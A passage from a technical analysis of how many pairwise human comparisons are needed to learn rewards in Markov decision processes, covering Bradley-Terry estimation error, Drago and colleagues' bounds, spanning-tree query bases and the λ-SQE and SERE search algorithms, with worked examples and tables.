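In the last row, the starting state is random, so the agent never chooses between the two items. A missing comparison also does not reduce the return if it concerns two actions that are both worse than a third. It reduces the return only when it leads the agent to pass over the best option in a situation it reaches, and the loss then depends on the true gap between that option and the one chosen.

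### Finding only the best behaviour

A learner that only needs to act well does not have to learn most of the order. In a one-step problem, it can go through the actions in each state and compare each new action with the best so far. This takes S(A − 1) questions, or 20 with 5 states and 5 actions, while the full order takes at least 84. No method can guarantee success with fewer than S(A − 1), because every action except the best one in its state has to lose at least one comparison. An offline learner would need 50 questions, since any two of the five actions in a state could be the top two.

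The saving extends to longer problems if actions have deterministic outcomes that the learner knows. The learner can work backwards, first finding the best action in each state at the last step. At each earlier step, it already knows the best continuation after every action. It can therefore find the best action in a state by comparing complete runs that reach the state in the same way, take different actions there, and then follow the best continuation. This takes at most HS(A − 1) questions, or 100 in the example with five steps, compared with 420 for ordering the state-action pairs.

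Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result of this kind in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*. The result covers any problem where each option is a set of items from a pool of n, and an option's value is the sum of its items' unknown weights. A learner can find the best option with a number of comparisons that grows roughly as n², ignoring logarithmic factors, however many options there are. A deterministic MDP with one starting state is one such problem, with the possible runs as options and the HSA rewards as weights.

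The method draws a random sample of options, sorts it by asking questions, and discards every option that the sorted sample proves to be no better than the sample's best option. Each round eliminates at least half of the remaining options on average. The limit applies only to the number of questions, and finding which options to discard may take exponential computing time.

None of these methods carries over to problems with random outcomes, where the best policy can depend on the sizes of rewards, as in the earlier choice between a risky and a safe action. Even a complete, noise-free order may not determine those sizes.

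### Trade-offs between steps

The limits of 1,500 and 420 cover only the order within each step, but a compatible reward must order whole trajectories. With one state, two actions and two steps, two questions can show that a2 is better than a1 at both steps. They don't show whether the person prefers a2 then a1 or a1 then a2, because that depends on which step has the larger gap in reward between the two actions. The learner needs a third question to find out, although the offline formula gives a limit of two. In a larger MDP where taking the better action now rules out the better action later, the agent's best choice could depend on the third answer.

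For two-step trajectories in general, the task is to sort all sums of one number from each of two lists, where each list contains the n = SA rewards of one step. According to *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems* (Kane, Lovett and Moran, 2017), Michael Fredman found in 1976 that there are few enough possible orders for on the order of n log n answers to tell them apart in principle, but that comparing sums two at a time takes on the order of n² questions.

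One case shows where the extra questions come from. Suppose the 25 rewards at each step are almost evenly spaced, and every gap between neighbours at step 1 is slightly larger than every gap at step 2. To order the trajectories correctly, the learner has to know that each of the 24 gaps at step 1 is larger than each of the 24 gaps at step 2. Any one of these 24 × 24 = 576 facts could be false without changing the answer to any other question, so an active learner has to check them all. Sorting the two steps separately has a limit of 168 questions.

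An offline learner needs far more questions. For any question, there is some reward under which the two trajectories are almost tied and no other question reveals which is better. The learner's list must therefore include every question, except that when several differ only in the part their two trajectories share, it needs just one of them. For two steps, that is 180,600 questions, compared with 600 from the formula for separate steps.

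The number of questions can grow exponentially with the horizon, even for an active learner. In an MDP with one state and two actions, a trajectory is determined by the steps at which the agent takes a2, so ordering the trajectories means ordering sets of steps by their total weight. Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko (2011) proved in *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* that, for a set of n items, some such orders contain F(n+1) comparisons that could each be reversed on its own, where F is the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, .... To confirm such an order, a learner must ask about every one of these comparisons.

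| Steps | Questions to order each step separately | Questions that some trajectory orders require, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 89 |
| 20 | 20 | 10,946 |
| 30 | 30 | 1,346,269 |

Drago and colleagues assume additive rewards partly to stop the number of questions from growing exponentially with the horizon. This assumption isn't enough to prevent that growth when answers contain no noise and the learner must find the exact order of all trajectories. Their two limits still hold, but a learner that asks only that many questions may fall far short of their goal.

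A richer kind of question would remove the exponential growth. Kane and colleagues also let the learner ask which of two gaps is larger, which here means asking whether τ1 beats τ2 by more than τ3 beats τ4. With n rewards at each of two steps, the number of questions then falls to the order of n log² n. For longer trajectories, their general theorem gives a number that grows only polynomially with H, S and A. But the person then has to judge how much better one behaviour is than another, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

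### Comparing runs that could never happen

The limits for separate steps also assume that the learner can show impossible runs. Suppose a household robot's states are rooms, and the learner wants to compare being in the kitchen with being in the garage at step 3. To keep everything else the same, the learner might have to show the robot in the kitchen at step 2, in the garage at step 3 and back in the kitchen at step 4, even if no door connects the two rooms. A simulator or an edited video could show this run, but a real robot could not perform it, and the person would have to judge it as if it made sense.

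If the learner can show only possible runs, it often has to compare a state together with the steps that lead into and out of it, and the limits also change. For example, with a single starting state and 5 actions, only 5 of the 25 state-action pairs can occur at step 1, so an offline learner has 10 pairings to check there instead of 300. Working backwards through a deterministic environment and Cohen-Addad and colleagues' method both need only possible runs. A learner that only has to find the best behaviour in such an environment therefore doesn't need impossible runs.

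## Estimating reward sizes from noisy answers

The exponential counts in the previous section came from trade-offs between steps, which a person who never errs reveals only one comparison at a time. When answers are noisy, a learner can estimate the size of each gap in reward by asking the same question many times. It can then add the gaps across steps to work out every trade-off without asking about each one.

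### From answers to rewards

In the procedure Drago and colleagues analyse, the learner asks a question n times and records the fraction p̂ of answers that favour the first trajectory. It then applies the inverse sigmoid, ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)), to estimate the difference between two rewards at the same step. When it has enough differences, it solves a system of linear equations for the rewards.

Take the four trajectories with true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the learner asks about each neighbouring pair 100 times, and the better trajectory wins 70, 76 and 73 times. The equations are:

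r(τ4) − r(τ3) = ln(73/27) = 0.99
r(τ3) − r(τ2) = ln(76/24) = 1.15
r(τ2) − r(τ1) = ln(70/30) = 0.85
r(τ1) = 0

The last line is a convention that fixes the free constant. Solving from the bottom up gives rewards of 0, 0.85, 2.00 and 2.99.

With SA state-action pairs at a step, SA − 1 comparisons and one such convention give SA equations in SA unknowns. The solution is unique as long as the comparisons link all the pairs. If the person could report exact probabilities, the learner would need to ask each question only once, so H(SA − 1) questions would determine the compatible rewards. With 3 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, that is 40 questions. Fewer can't be enough, because each probability gives one equation, and HSA unknowns with H free constants require H(SA − 1) equations. Drago and colleagues use this only as an intermediate case, since nobody can report such probabilities.

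### Lopsided comparisons magnify errors

Near the true probability p, the inverse sigmoid multiplies a small error in p̂ by 1/(p(1 − p)). That factor is 4 when the person is equally likely to choose either trajectory and about 22 when the better one wins 95% of the time. The fraction p̂ itself has variance p(1 − p)/n if the n answers are independent, so the estimated gap has a variance of about

(1/(p(1 − p)))² × p(1 − p)/n = 1/(n p(1 − p)).

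The table shows how many answers bring the standard deviation of the estimated gap down to 0.1:

| True gap | Chance that the better one wins | p(1 − p) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 950 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

The method can fail completely when there are few answers. If all the answers to a question agree, p̂ is 0 or 1 and the inverse sigmoid is infinite. For a gap of 3, this happens to 38% of learners that ask the question 20 times. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) gives this as the reason that methods based on the inverse sigmoid fail when each pair has few answers.

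The standard alternative is maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make the whole set of answers most probable. It can handle a question with unanimous answers if other comparisons connect the same two items by another route. A chain has no other route, and each gap appears in only one question. The most likely value of the gap is therefore the inverse sigmoid of that question's fraction, so the two methods give the same result.

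Lester Ford proved in 1957 that maximum likelihood has a finite solution exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). A chain of comparisons fails this condition if the answers to any one question are unanimous, because splitting the chain there leaves one group with no wins over the other. A learner can still get finite rewards by penalising large values, starting from a prior belief about the rewards, or capping each reward gap at R_max.

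### Errors accumulate along a chain

In a chain, the learner estimates each reward by adding up the gaps between it and the item fixed at zero, so the error in the reward is the sum of the errors in those gaps. In the example above, the gap errors were −0.15, +0.15 and −0.01. The first two cancelled, which left τ4 almost exactly right. If the answers to all three questions had split 70 to 30, the estimates would have been 0, 0.85, 1.69 and 2.54, and τ4 would have been off by 0.46.

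When the errors along a chain all have the same sign, the total error grows in proportion to the number of links. Independent errors partly cancel, so their total typically grows only with the square root of that number. Much of the disagreement about how many answers a chain needs comes from whether the errors are assumed to have the same sign or to be independent.

### Where S⁴A⁴ comes from

Drago and colleagues fix a chain and ask how often the learner must repeat each question so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no reward at a given step is wrong by more than ε. They get the number in five steps:

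1. They measure errors by the square root of the sum of their squares. On this measure, solving the linear system magnifies the errors in the gaps by at most 2SA/π.
2. There are SA − 1 gaps, so their combined error is at most √(SA − 1) times the largest single one. The learner therefore has to know every gap to within g = πε/(2SA√(SA − 1)).
3. An error of g in a gap corresponds to an error of about p(1 − p)g in the probability. The smallest value of p(1 − p) in the chain is its index, V, so an error of about Vg is safe for every question.
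4. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n yes-or-no answers is likely to stray from its true mean. It gives n of order ln(1/δ)/(V²g²), which becomes S³A³ ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²) after substituting for g.
5. Each step has SA − 1 questions and there are H steps, which brings the total to

S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ)/(ε²V²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

The first step of the proof uses the eigenvalues of a matrix whose last diagonal entry is mistakenly given as 2 instead of 1. The bound still holds because the last equation, r = 0, has no error to magnify. With nine state-action pairs, for instance, the true magnification is at most 5.4, and the proof allows for 5.7.

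The horizon appears only once because ε limits the error in each reward, not the policy's loss. The loss is at most 2He, so controlling it requires shrinking ε in proportion to 1/H, and the total then grows as H³.

The size of the rewards affects the number of questions through V. When neighbours in the chain differ by 5, V is 0.0066 and the factor 1/V² is about 1,400 times larger than for ties. Drago and colleagues describe the number of questions as polynomial, and it is polynomial in S, A and H for a fixed V. But V shrinks exponentially as the largest gap between neighbours in the chain grows, and if the rewards fall into two distant clusters, every chain has to cross the gap between them.

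### Twelve million answers or five thousand

Consider 3 states, 3 actions, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and V = 0.24. These values fit nine evenly spaced rewards for which the person prefers the better of two neighbours 60% of the time. Each gap is then 0.41 and the rewards span 3.2, so a tolerance of 0.5 is not demanding. The explicit formula in Drago and colleagues' proof is

n ≥ [8e S²A²(SA − 1)/(π²ε²V²)] × ln(12e S²A²(SA − 1)/(π²ε²V²δ)).

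The first factor is about 99,000 and the logarithm is 14.9, so their product is 1.48 million answers per question. The chain has eight questions, so one step takes 11.8 million answers. At four seconds per answer, a person working nonstop would need about a year and a half.

A standard large-sample calculation, not in their paper, gives a far smaller number. Each estimated gap has variance 1/(0.24n), so the sum of all eight errors has variance 8/(0.24n), or 33.3/n. The chance that any running total along the chain exceeds 0.5 is at most about twice the chance that the final total does. Keeping the chance for any running total below 5% requires 0.5 to be at least 2.24 standard deviations of the final total, which gives n ≈ 670. The eight questions then need about 5,400 answers in total, or about six hours.

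The difference is a factor of about 2,200. It has several sources, and removing them one at a time shows how much each contributes (the last column ignores logarithmic factors):

| Calculation | Answers per step | Growth with SA |
|---|---|---|
| Drago and colleagues' explicit formula | 11,800,000 | (SA)⁴ |
| Without rounding a factor of 1.06 up to e | 4,300,000 | (SA)⁴ |
| Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, after the last answer | 450,000 | (SA)⁴ |
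| Limiting only the largest reward error, by adding up gap errors | 116,000 | (SA)³ |
| Letting independent errors cancel | 5,400 | (SA)² |

The rounding in the second row simplifies the formula without changing its order of growth. The third row drops the requirement that the estimates be accurate after every round of questions simultaneously. A learner that fixes the number of questions in advance needs accurate estimates only at the end.

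In the fourth row, the learner has to control a different error. Drago and colleagues define success by the largest error in any reward, but their proof bounds the square root of the sum of squared errors, which is never smaller and is often much larger. Adding up the gap errors along the chain is enough to bound the largest error. This requires each gap to be accurate to within ε/(SA − 1) and removes a full factor of SA.

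Cancellation between errors reduces the number of answers in the last row by a factor of about 12, and replacing Hoeffding's inequality with a normal approximation accounts for the rest of the reduction. The earlier rows cover the case where all eight errors are at their limit in the same direction. Even errors of any size all have the same sign in only one of 128 cases. Meeting the stricter sum-of-squares target would take about 16,000 answers by the large-sample calculation, still far below 11.8 million.

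Hoeffding's inequality is also loose because it uses the largest possible variance of an answer, 1/4, instead of the actual variance. This hardly matters in this example, where the actual variance is 0.24, but for more lopsided questions it multiplies the number of answers by about 5.5 for a gap of 3 and by 38 for a gap of 5. An inequality that used the actual variance would replace 1/V² in the bound with 1/V when the tolerance is small. The formula also sets the number of repetitions for every question to what the most lopsided one requires, so one large gap increases the number of answers collected for all the others.

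Drago and colleagues' guarantee holds for any number of answers that satisfies the formula, while the large-sample figure relies on an approximation that improves as n grows. That approximation is good with 670 answers to each question and 60–40 splits, but it would be useless with a dozen answers to a very lopsided question. Both figures assume that the person answers each repetition independently, without remembering the previous answer.

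### How few answers could be enough

Drago and colleagues prove no lower bound for noisy answers. Their minimum of H(SA − 1) applies to exact probabilities, so S⁴A⁴ is a guarantee for their procedure, not a measure of how hard the problem is. Research on ranking items with the Bradley-Terry model better indicates the difficulty. For a single step, the n items being ranked correspond to the SA state-action pairs.

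Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied almost the same procedure, which applies an inverse sigmoid and then solves a linear system. They allowed any connected set of comparisons, each repeated k times. For n items in a line, they proved that the error grows at most as √(n/k) once k is large enough. Keeping the error constant therefore takes k proportional to n, and a total number of answers proportional to n². They also proved that, for a fixed set of comparisons, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They measured relative error in the exponentials of the rewards, so the result carries over directly only when the rewards span a limited range. Within that range, the number of answers a chain needs grows as (SA)² rather than (SA)⁴.

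Their analysis treats the comparisons as resistors in an electrical network. In Chen's version, each resistance is the variance of the estimated gap, 1/(k p(1 − p)). Resistances in a row add up, as errors do along a chain, and parallel routes between two items lower the resistance between them. Chen showed that this effective resistance equals the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. Given enough answers, maximum likelihood comes close to this bound for every pair of items. The result requires only that items compared directly have similar rewards, even if the ends of the chain are far apart. For the chain of nine, the resistance from end to end is 8/(0.24n), the same variance that led to the figure of 5,400 answers, so an unbiased method couldn't do much better with the same questions.

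A learner can do better than n² by adding comparisons that shorten the routes between items. Most of the statistical work assumes that pairs are chosen at random, each with the same probability, and looks for the smallest probability at which the largest error still vanishes as n grows. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved in 1999 that comparing every pair is enough. In 2020 Ruijian Han and co-workers reduced the probability to order (log n)³/n, or order n log³ n comparisons in total. Sun, Shen and Ton still describe this as the best known result in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), alongside a lower bound of order n log n.

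Fang and colleagues report that other work had already closed that gap. It used an analysis that removes one item at a time and measures how little the other estimates move, and this lowered the required probability of comparing each pair to the order of log n/n. The probability can't go lower, because some items would then probably never be compared. For 500 items, ignoring constants, the learner would compare about 48% of all pairs at (log n)³/n and about 1.2% at log n/n.

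These thresholds tell a learner when the errors start to vanish, not how many answers it needs for an accuracy of ε. For that it needs a rate. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) gives one of the order of

e^(2M) × √(log n/(np)) × log n/log(np),

where p is now the probability of comparing a pair and M measures how widely the rewards are spread. The later work removes the last factor. Each item takes part in about np comparisons, so an error of ε requires np to be of order log n/ε², and the total is then of order n log n/ε² for a fixed spread. Apart from the logarithm, this grows in proportion to the number of items, where Drago and colleagues' bound grows with its fourth power. The factor e^(2M) is the cost of choosing pairs at random, since many of them will be lopsided.

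The newest general result drops the assumption that all pairs are equally likely. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, proved that, for rewards with a bounded range, the error in the gap between items i and j is at most of order

√(R_ij log n) + (log n)²/λ₂.

Here R_ij is the effective resistance between the two items. The spectral gap λ₂ is small when only a few comparisons connect two large groups of items. For a chain, the first term again gives a total of order n², up to logarithmic factors. The second term makes the general result weaker than the direct calculation unless ε is below roughly 1/n.

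For random comparisons with unequal probabilities, all the errors vanish as long as n times the smallest probability grows faster than (log n)². Han and colleagues also showed that, under a stronger condition, the error in a chosen gap approaches a normal distribution whose variance the learner can estimate from the answers. A learner could use this to check how uncertain each gap still is, instead of fixing a worst-case number of repetitions in advance.

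The bounds can require far more comparisons than are needed in practice. Sun and colleagues cite a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million human comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each chatbot. If p(1 − p) is typically 0.2 and the comparisons are well spread, the estimated gap between two chatbots has a standard deviation of about 0.02. For a chain of 130 items, Drago and colleagues' formula would require nearly a trillion answers to guarantee an accuracy of 0.5, again with V = 0.24.

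People who train reward models for language models usually compare each answer with only one other, which gives N/2 comparisons for N answers. No method can estimate N separate rewards from so few comparisons, so the learner has to predict rewards from features that the answers share.

Sharing information in this way introduces its own errors. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* by Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), a small neural network learned 256 scores between −1 and 1 from simulated Bradley-Terry answers. Its typical error was 0.24 with 128 answers and 0.10 with 131,072. If the error had shrunk with the square root of the number of answers, it would have fallen by a factor of 32. By the large-sample formula, estimating each score separately from the larger set would have left an error of about 0.06. The network was trained for a fixed number of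 passes through the data, so part of the remaining error may come from training rather than noise in the answers.

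## Choosing the set of comparisons that fixes the reward

The previous section estimated how often the learner must repeat each question in a given chain of comparisons. Many other sets of questions would determine the same rewards, and some need far fewer answers than others.

### A query basis is a tree

The SA state-action pairs at one step can be drawn as points, with a line between two points whenever the learner compares them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the comparisons determine every gap in reward exactly when the lines connect all the points, directly or through other points. If the points split into two groups with no line between them, the learner could add a constant to every reward in one group without contradicting any answer. The smallest set of lines that connects all the points is called a spanning tree, and it has SA − 1 lines and no loops. A query basis consists of one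 spanning tree for each step.

In a tree, exactly one path joins any two points. The learner estimates the gap between them by adding the gaps along that path, and if the answers are independent, the variances also add. *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) calls this structure a tree metric, because variances add along the branches as distances do.

Four items can form 16 different trees. Twelve are chains, and the other four are stars, which compare one item with each of the rest. Nine items can form 4,782,969 trees, most of which are neither chains nor stars.

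Drago and colleagues define a chain by the pattern of 1s and −1s in its matrix of questions. Their example of a basis that isn't a chain compares τ1 with τ2, τ1 with τ3, and τ3 with τ4. Drawn as a graph, these comparisons do form a chain, from τ2 to τ1 to τ3 to τ4. They fail the definition only because of the order of the two trajectories in the first question, which doesn't affect what we learn from the answer.

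### Why the index favours neighbours

The index V of a basis is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among its comparisons, which is the value for the most unequal one. The bound for a fixed chain is proportional to 1/V², so Drago and colleagues look for the basis with the highest index.

A chain in order of reward, which compares each item with the next one up, always minimizes the largest reward difference within a comparison. That difference is the widest gap between neighbours in the order. No tree can do better, because every tree must compare some item above this gap with one below it, and those two items differ by at least as much as the gap.

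In the running example, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, every comparison in the neighbour chain has a gap of 1, so V is 0.197. A star centred on τ1, the worst trajectory, has gaps of 1, 2 and 3, and its V is 0.045. If the factor 1/V² applied to both, the star would need 19 times as many answers as the chain.

Drago and colleagues remark that this seems counterintuitive, because a clear preference ought to be more informative than a mild one, and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley-Terry model. Much of the explanation is that their goal is to measure the size of a gap to a fixed precision. To do that, the learner has to count the person's mistakes, which are rare when the preference is clear. A clear preference does make the direction of a gap easier to learn. With 95% reliability, a single answer gives the direction of a gap of 3, whereas a gap of 0.1 takes about 1,100 answers.

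### The index ignores the length of the route

V describes a single question, but the error in an estimated gap depends on every question along the route. After n answers to one question, the variance of the estimated gap, 1/(n p(1 − p)), equals

(2 + 2cosh(gap))/n,

where cosh(x) is the average of eˣ and e⁻ˣ. The variance is 4/n for a tie and grows roughly as e^gap/n for large gaps. Adding these variances along each route gives a fuller comparison of chains and stars. The last two columns show the variance multiplied by n, with n answers to each question:

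| Rewards | Basis | V | Best against worst item | Least certain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Neighbour chain | 0.197 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Star on τ1 | 0.045 | 22.1 | 31.7 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | Star on τ2 | 0.105 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Neighbour chain | 0.249 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Star on τ1 | 0.244 | 4.1 | 8.1 |

When the rewards are close together, the star centred on τ1 estimates the difference between the best and worst items with about a third of the chain's variance, because it compares them directly, yet the chain has the higher index. Even with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, a star centred on τ2 does slightly better than the chain, although the star's index is only about half as high.

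More items make the contrast sharper. For nine evenly spaced rewards, the least certain difference has these variances, again multiplied by n:

| Distance from worst to best | Neighbour chain | Star on the middle item | Star on the worst item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 35 | 29 | 232 |
| 8 | 41 | 113 | 4,082 |

The chain ranks first on the index in all three rows. The star on the middle item has lower variance until the rewards span about 5.5. The chain's big advantage is that it never performs very badly, as a star can when its centre is badly placed.

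### What statisticians found about comparison graphs

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied which pairs to compare when the learner fixes its questions in advance and the rewards lie in a known range. For d items and n answers in total, they proved that the best achievable squared error, summed over the items, is of order d²/n. A star and an even spread of answers over all pairs both achieve this order. A chain has a larger error, between order d³/n and order d⁴/n.

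Their bounds leave out constant factors, but for nearly equal rewards the large-sample variances are easy to calculate exactly. The table shows how many answers a chain and a star need in total, relative to spreading the answers evenly over all pairs:

| Items | Chain, same average squared error | Star, same average squared error | Chain, same worst difference | Star, same worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
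| 9 | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| 25 | 8.7 times | 1.9 times | 24 times | 2 times |
| 50 | 17 times | 2.0 times | 49 times | 2 times |

A query basis minimises the number of distinct comparisons, but the person's time depends on the total number of answers. When there are many items with nearly equal rewards, any basis wastes about half of the answers or more. Comparing all pairs requires at least one answer per pair, so when answers are few, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a sparse graph in which each item takes part in only a few comparisons but short routes connect all the items.

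They also tested the theory with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who judged the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. For each task, 140 workers each answered questions from one of five comparison graphs. Overall, comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest. The chains ordered the items arbitrarily, so the experiment doesn't show how well a chain ordered by reward would have done.

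Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They proved that with four or more items, a tree can be the optimal design only if it is a chain, never a star. The two results differ because they use different measures of error. Kahle and colleagues minimise the volume of the joint confidence region for all the rewards (D-optimality). When every comparison in a tree gets the same number of answers, this volume depends only on the product of p(1 − p) over the comparisons. Every tree therefore gives the same volume when the rewards are equal, even though the chain's region is long and thin, with a large error in the difference between the rewards at its two ends.

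Kahle and colleagues also show that the chain is D-optimal among all designs, including those that are not trees, exactly when no direct comparison between two items has a lower variance than the route between them along the chain. For evenly spaced rewards, this holds when neighbours differ by at least 1.06, so that the person prefers the better one at least 74% of the time. The running example narrowly fails the condition, because comparing τ1 with τ3 directly gives a variance of 9.5/n, against 10.2/n for the route through τ2.

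With four equal rewards, the best design gives each of the six pairs the same number of answers. As the rewards move apart, the best design drops the most unequal pairs one by one. In a case Kahle and colleagues studied, with rewards in the proportions 0, 2, 4 and 5, a chain became optimal once the third reward was about 2.9 above the lowest. When the gaps are very large, spreading answers evenly takes twice as many answers as the chain. Because the best design depends on the rewards the learner is trying to find, Kahle and colleagues suggest running a small screening experiment first to get rough values.

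A tree also depends heavily on the Bradley-Terry formula being right. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) considers a weaker model in which the better item wins with the same probability whatever the gap. In a star, every item better than the centre then beats it equally often, so no number of answers can put those items in order. The same problem arises in any graph with a large group of items that the learner never compares with one another, and every tree contains such a group with at least half the items. Adding one comparison that closes a loop lets the learner check the formula, because the estimated gaps around the loop should sum to zero.

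Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of a well-connected graph to rewards represented by a neural network or a weighted sum of features. For any two different reward functions, they divide the disagreement on the compared pairs by the disagreement on the pairs that matter at test time, and they define connectivity as the smallest such ratio. When each item has its own separate reward, connectivity reduces to the graph measure that Shah and colleagues use. They prove that the limit on the error shrinks as connectivity rises. Their accuracy bound also depends on the margin, which is the gap between two true scores, because a small error can't reverse the order of two scores that are far apart.

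In experiments with 16 items, choosing almost only very poor or very good losing items lowered both connectivity and accuracy. Raising connectivity improved accuracy only when margins were already wide enough.

They then trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and responses. The model trained on HH-RLHF, which has many safety questions, had wider margins than the one trained on SHP but less than a quarter of the connectivity. It ranked 74% of test pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the SHP model. The model trained on UltraFeedback ranked 82% correctly, with the widest margins but less connectivity than the SHP model. This evidence is limited because it covers only four datasets, and the UltraFeedback model had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test.

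### Searching for the basis with the highest index

A learner that doesn't know the rewards can't put the items in order, so Drago and colleagues propose a search called λ-SQE, for Successive Query Elimination. It treats each step of the MDP separately:

1. It starts with a question for every pair of items, SA(SA − 1)/2 in all.
2. In each round, it asks every remaining question once and updates p̂, the fraction of answers that favour the first trajectory.
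3. After t rounds, it takes the interval from p̂ − β to p̂ + β, where β = √(ln(4SA(SA − 1)t²/δ)/(2t)). The lowest and highest values of p(1 − p) in that interval serve as a pessimistic and an optimistic weight for the question.
4. It runs a subroutine, BestBasis, on the pessimistic weights to find the tree with the highest guaranteed index.
5. For each question outside this tree, it runs BestBasis on the optimistic weights and forces that question into the result. If even this tree has a lower index than the guaranteed one, it discards the question.
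6. It recomputes the best optimistic and pessimistic trees. It stops if only SA − 1 questions remain or if the optimistic index is at most 1 + λ times the pessimistic one. Otherwise it starts another round.

At the end, it returns a basis, the fractions p̂ and the number of rounds.

BestBasis represents the remaining questions as edges in a graph and goes through them from the lowest weight to the highest, deleting each edge unless that would split the graph in two. The edges left form a tree whose smallest weight is as large as possible. To force a question into the tree, BestBasis gives it a weight above all the others.

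The search discards a question q after a number of rounds of order ln(1/δ)/Δ_q², ignoring logarithmic factors, where the gap Δ_q is the difference between the best possible index, V*, and the best index of any tree that contains q. In the running example with δ = 0.05, the explicit formula in the proof gives about 48,000 rounds for the two questions with a gap of 2 and 16,000 for the question with a gap of 3. Finding a chain of three questions could then take about 257,000 answers.

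Setting λ to zero demands the exact optimum, and often the search would never end. Take rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3. The widest gap between neighbours is 2, so a tree can compare the items worth 0 and 1 directly without lowering its index. For that question Δ_q is zero, and no number of answers justifies discarding it. With nine random rewards, some question like this nearly always exists. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend a positive λ, which caps the number of rounds at order

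(2 + λ)² ln(1/δ)/(λ²(V*)²).

The total number of answers is at most the sum, over all the questions, of whichever limit is smaller.

Under their printed definition, a chain X is λ-optimal if V(X) ≤ (1 + λ)V*. The inequality appears to be the wrong way round, since no index exceeds V* and every chain therefore satisfies it. The stopping rule supports V* ≤ (1 + λ)V(X) as the intended condition. With λ = 1, for example, the pessimistic tree has at least half the best possible index.

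The paper also calls the search result a chain, but BestBasis can return any tree. With rewards of 0, 0.5, 1 and 3, the star centred on the item worth 1 has the same index as the neighbour chain, so small errors in the weights can make BestBasis return the star instead. The guarantee still holds. The proof for chains limits the error that builds up between an item and the one whose reward the learner fixes at zero, and this error is no larger in any tree with the same number of items than in a chain that starts from the fixed item.

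### From the basis to the reward

Drago and colleagues' full algorithm is SERE, or Successive Elimination Reward Estimation. It first runs λ-SQE. It then asks every question in the chosen basis the same number of times, about S³A³ ln(1/δ)/(ε²v²), where v is a cautious estimate of the basis's index. Finally, it works out the rewards from the answers as in the previous section. The total number of answers is at most of order

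S⁴A⁴H(2 + λ)² ln(1/δ)/(ε²(2 − 3λ/2)²(V*)²) + S²A²H(2 + λ)² ln(1/δ)/(λ²(V*)²).

The first term comes from estimating the rewards and the second from the search. A small λ makes the second term large, while a large λ risks a poor basis. The first term becomes infinite at λ = 4/3, although the pseudocode allows values up to 3/2.

With λ of order ε/(SA), the two terms have the same order, and the total is S⁴A⁴H ln(1/δ)/(ε²(V*)²). Drago and colleagues point out that this matches the bound for a learner that knows the best basis from the start. The search seems to add nothing because the bound on the number of answers needed for estimation is so loose. As the previous section showed, about 5,400 answers could be enough for a chain of nine items, where the bound gives 11.8 million. The answers needed for the search are no longer a minor addition when estimation takes only 5,400.

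### What the search costs and when it pays

Drago and colleagues also tested the search on their random MDPs. With 3 states and 3 actions, they obtained these averages, where the last two columns also average over the steps:

| R_max | Rounds at λ = 0.1 | Rounds at λ = 1.0 | Best possible index | Index found at λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,300 | 342 | 0.245 | 0.242 |
| 3 | 38,300 | 900 | 0.210 | 0.207 |
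| 5 | 191,250 | 4,560 | 0.162 | 0.161 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the number of rounds by a factor of about 42 when R_max was 5, with almost no loss of index. The exact factor is very uncertain, since the 95% interval around 191,250 rounds is ±234,407, but the larger λ needed fewer rounds in every setting tested. It also always found a nearly optimal basis, so most of the extra rounds at λ = 0.1 went into confirming a choice that was already good.

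Counting rounds also understates the number of answers needed, because each round includes every remaining question. With nine items, there are 36 questions per step at first and never fewer than eight, so the 4,560 rounds could take between 36,000 and 164,000 answers per step. Balancing the two terms in the bound would require an even stricter λ than any in the simulations, since ε/(SA) is about 0.06 for nine items and ε = 0.5.

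When R_max is 1, searching for a basis with a higher V gains little. No two items at a step differ by more than 1, so every basis already has V of at least 0.197, and the maximum is 0.25. Searching could even increase the number of answers needed. In the table for nine evenly spaced rewards, the neighbour chain has more than three times the variance of the worst-placed star, so a learner that switched from the star to the chain would need more than three times as many answers.

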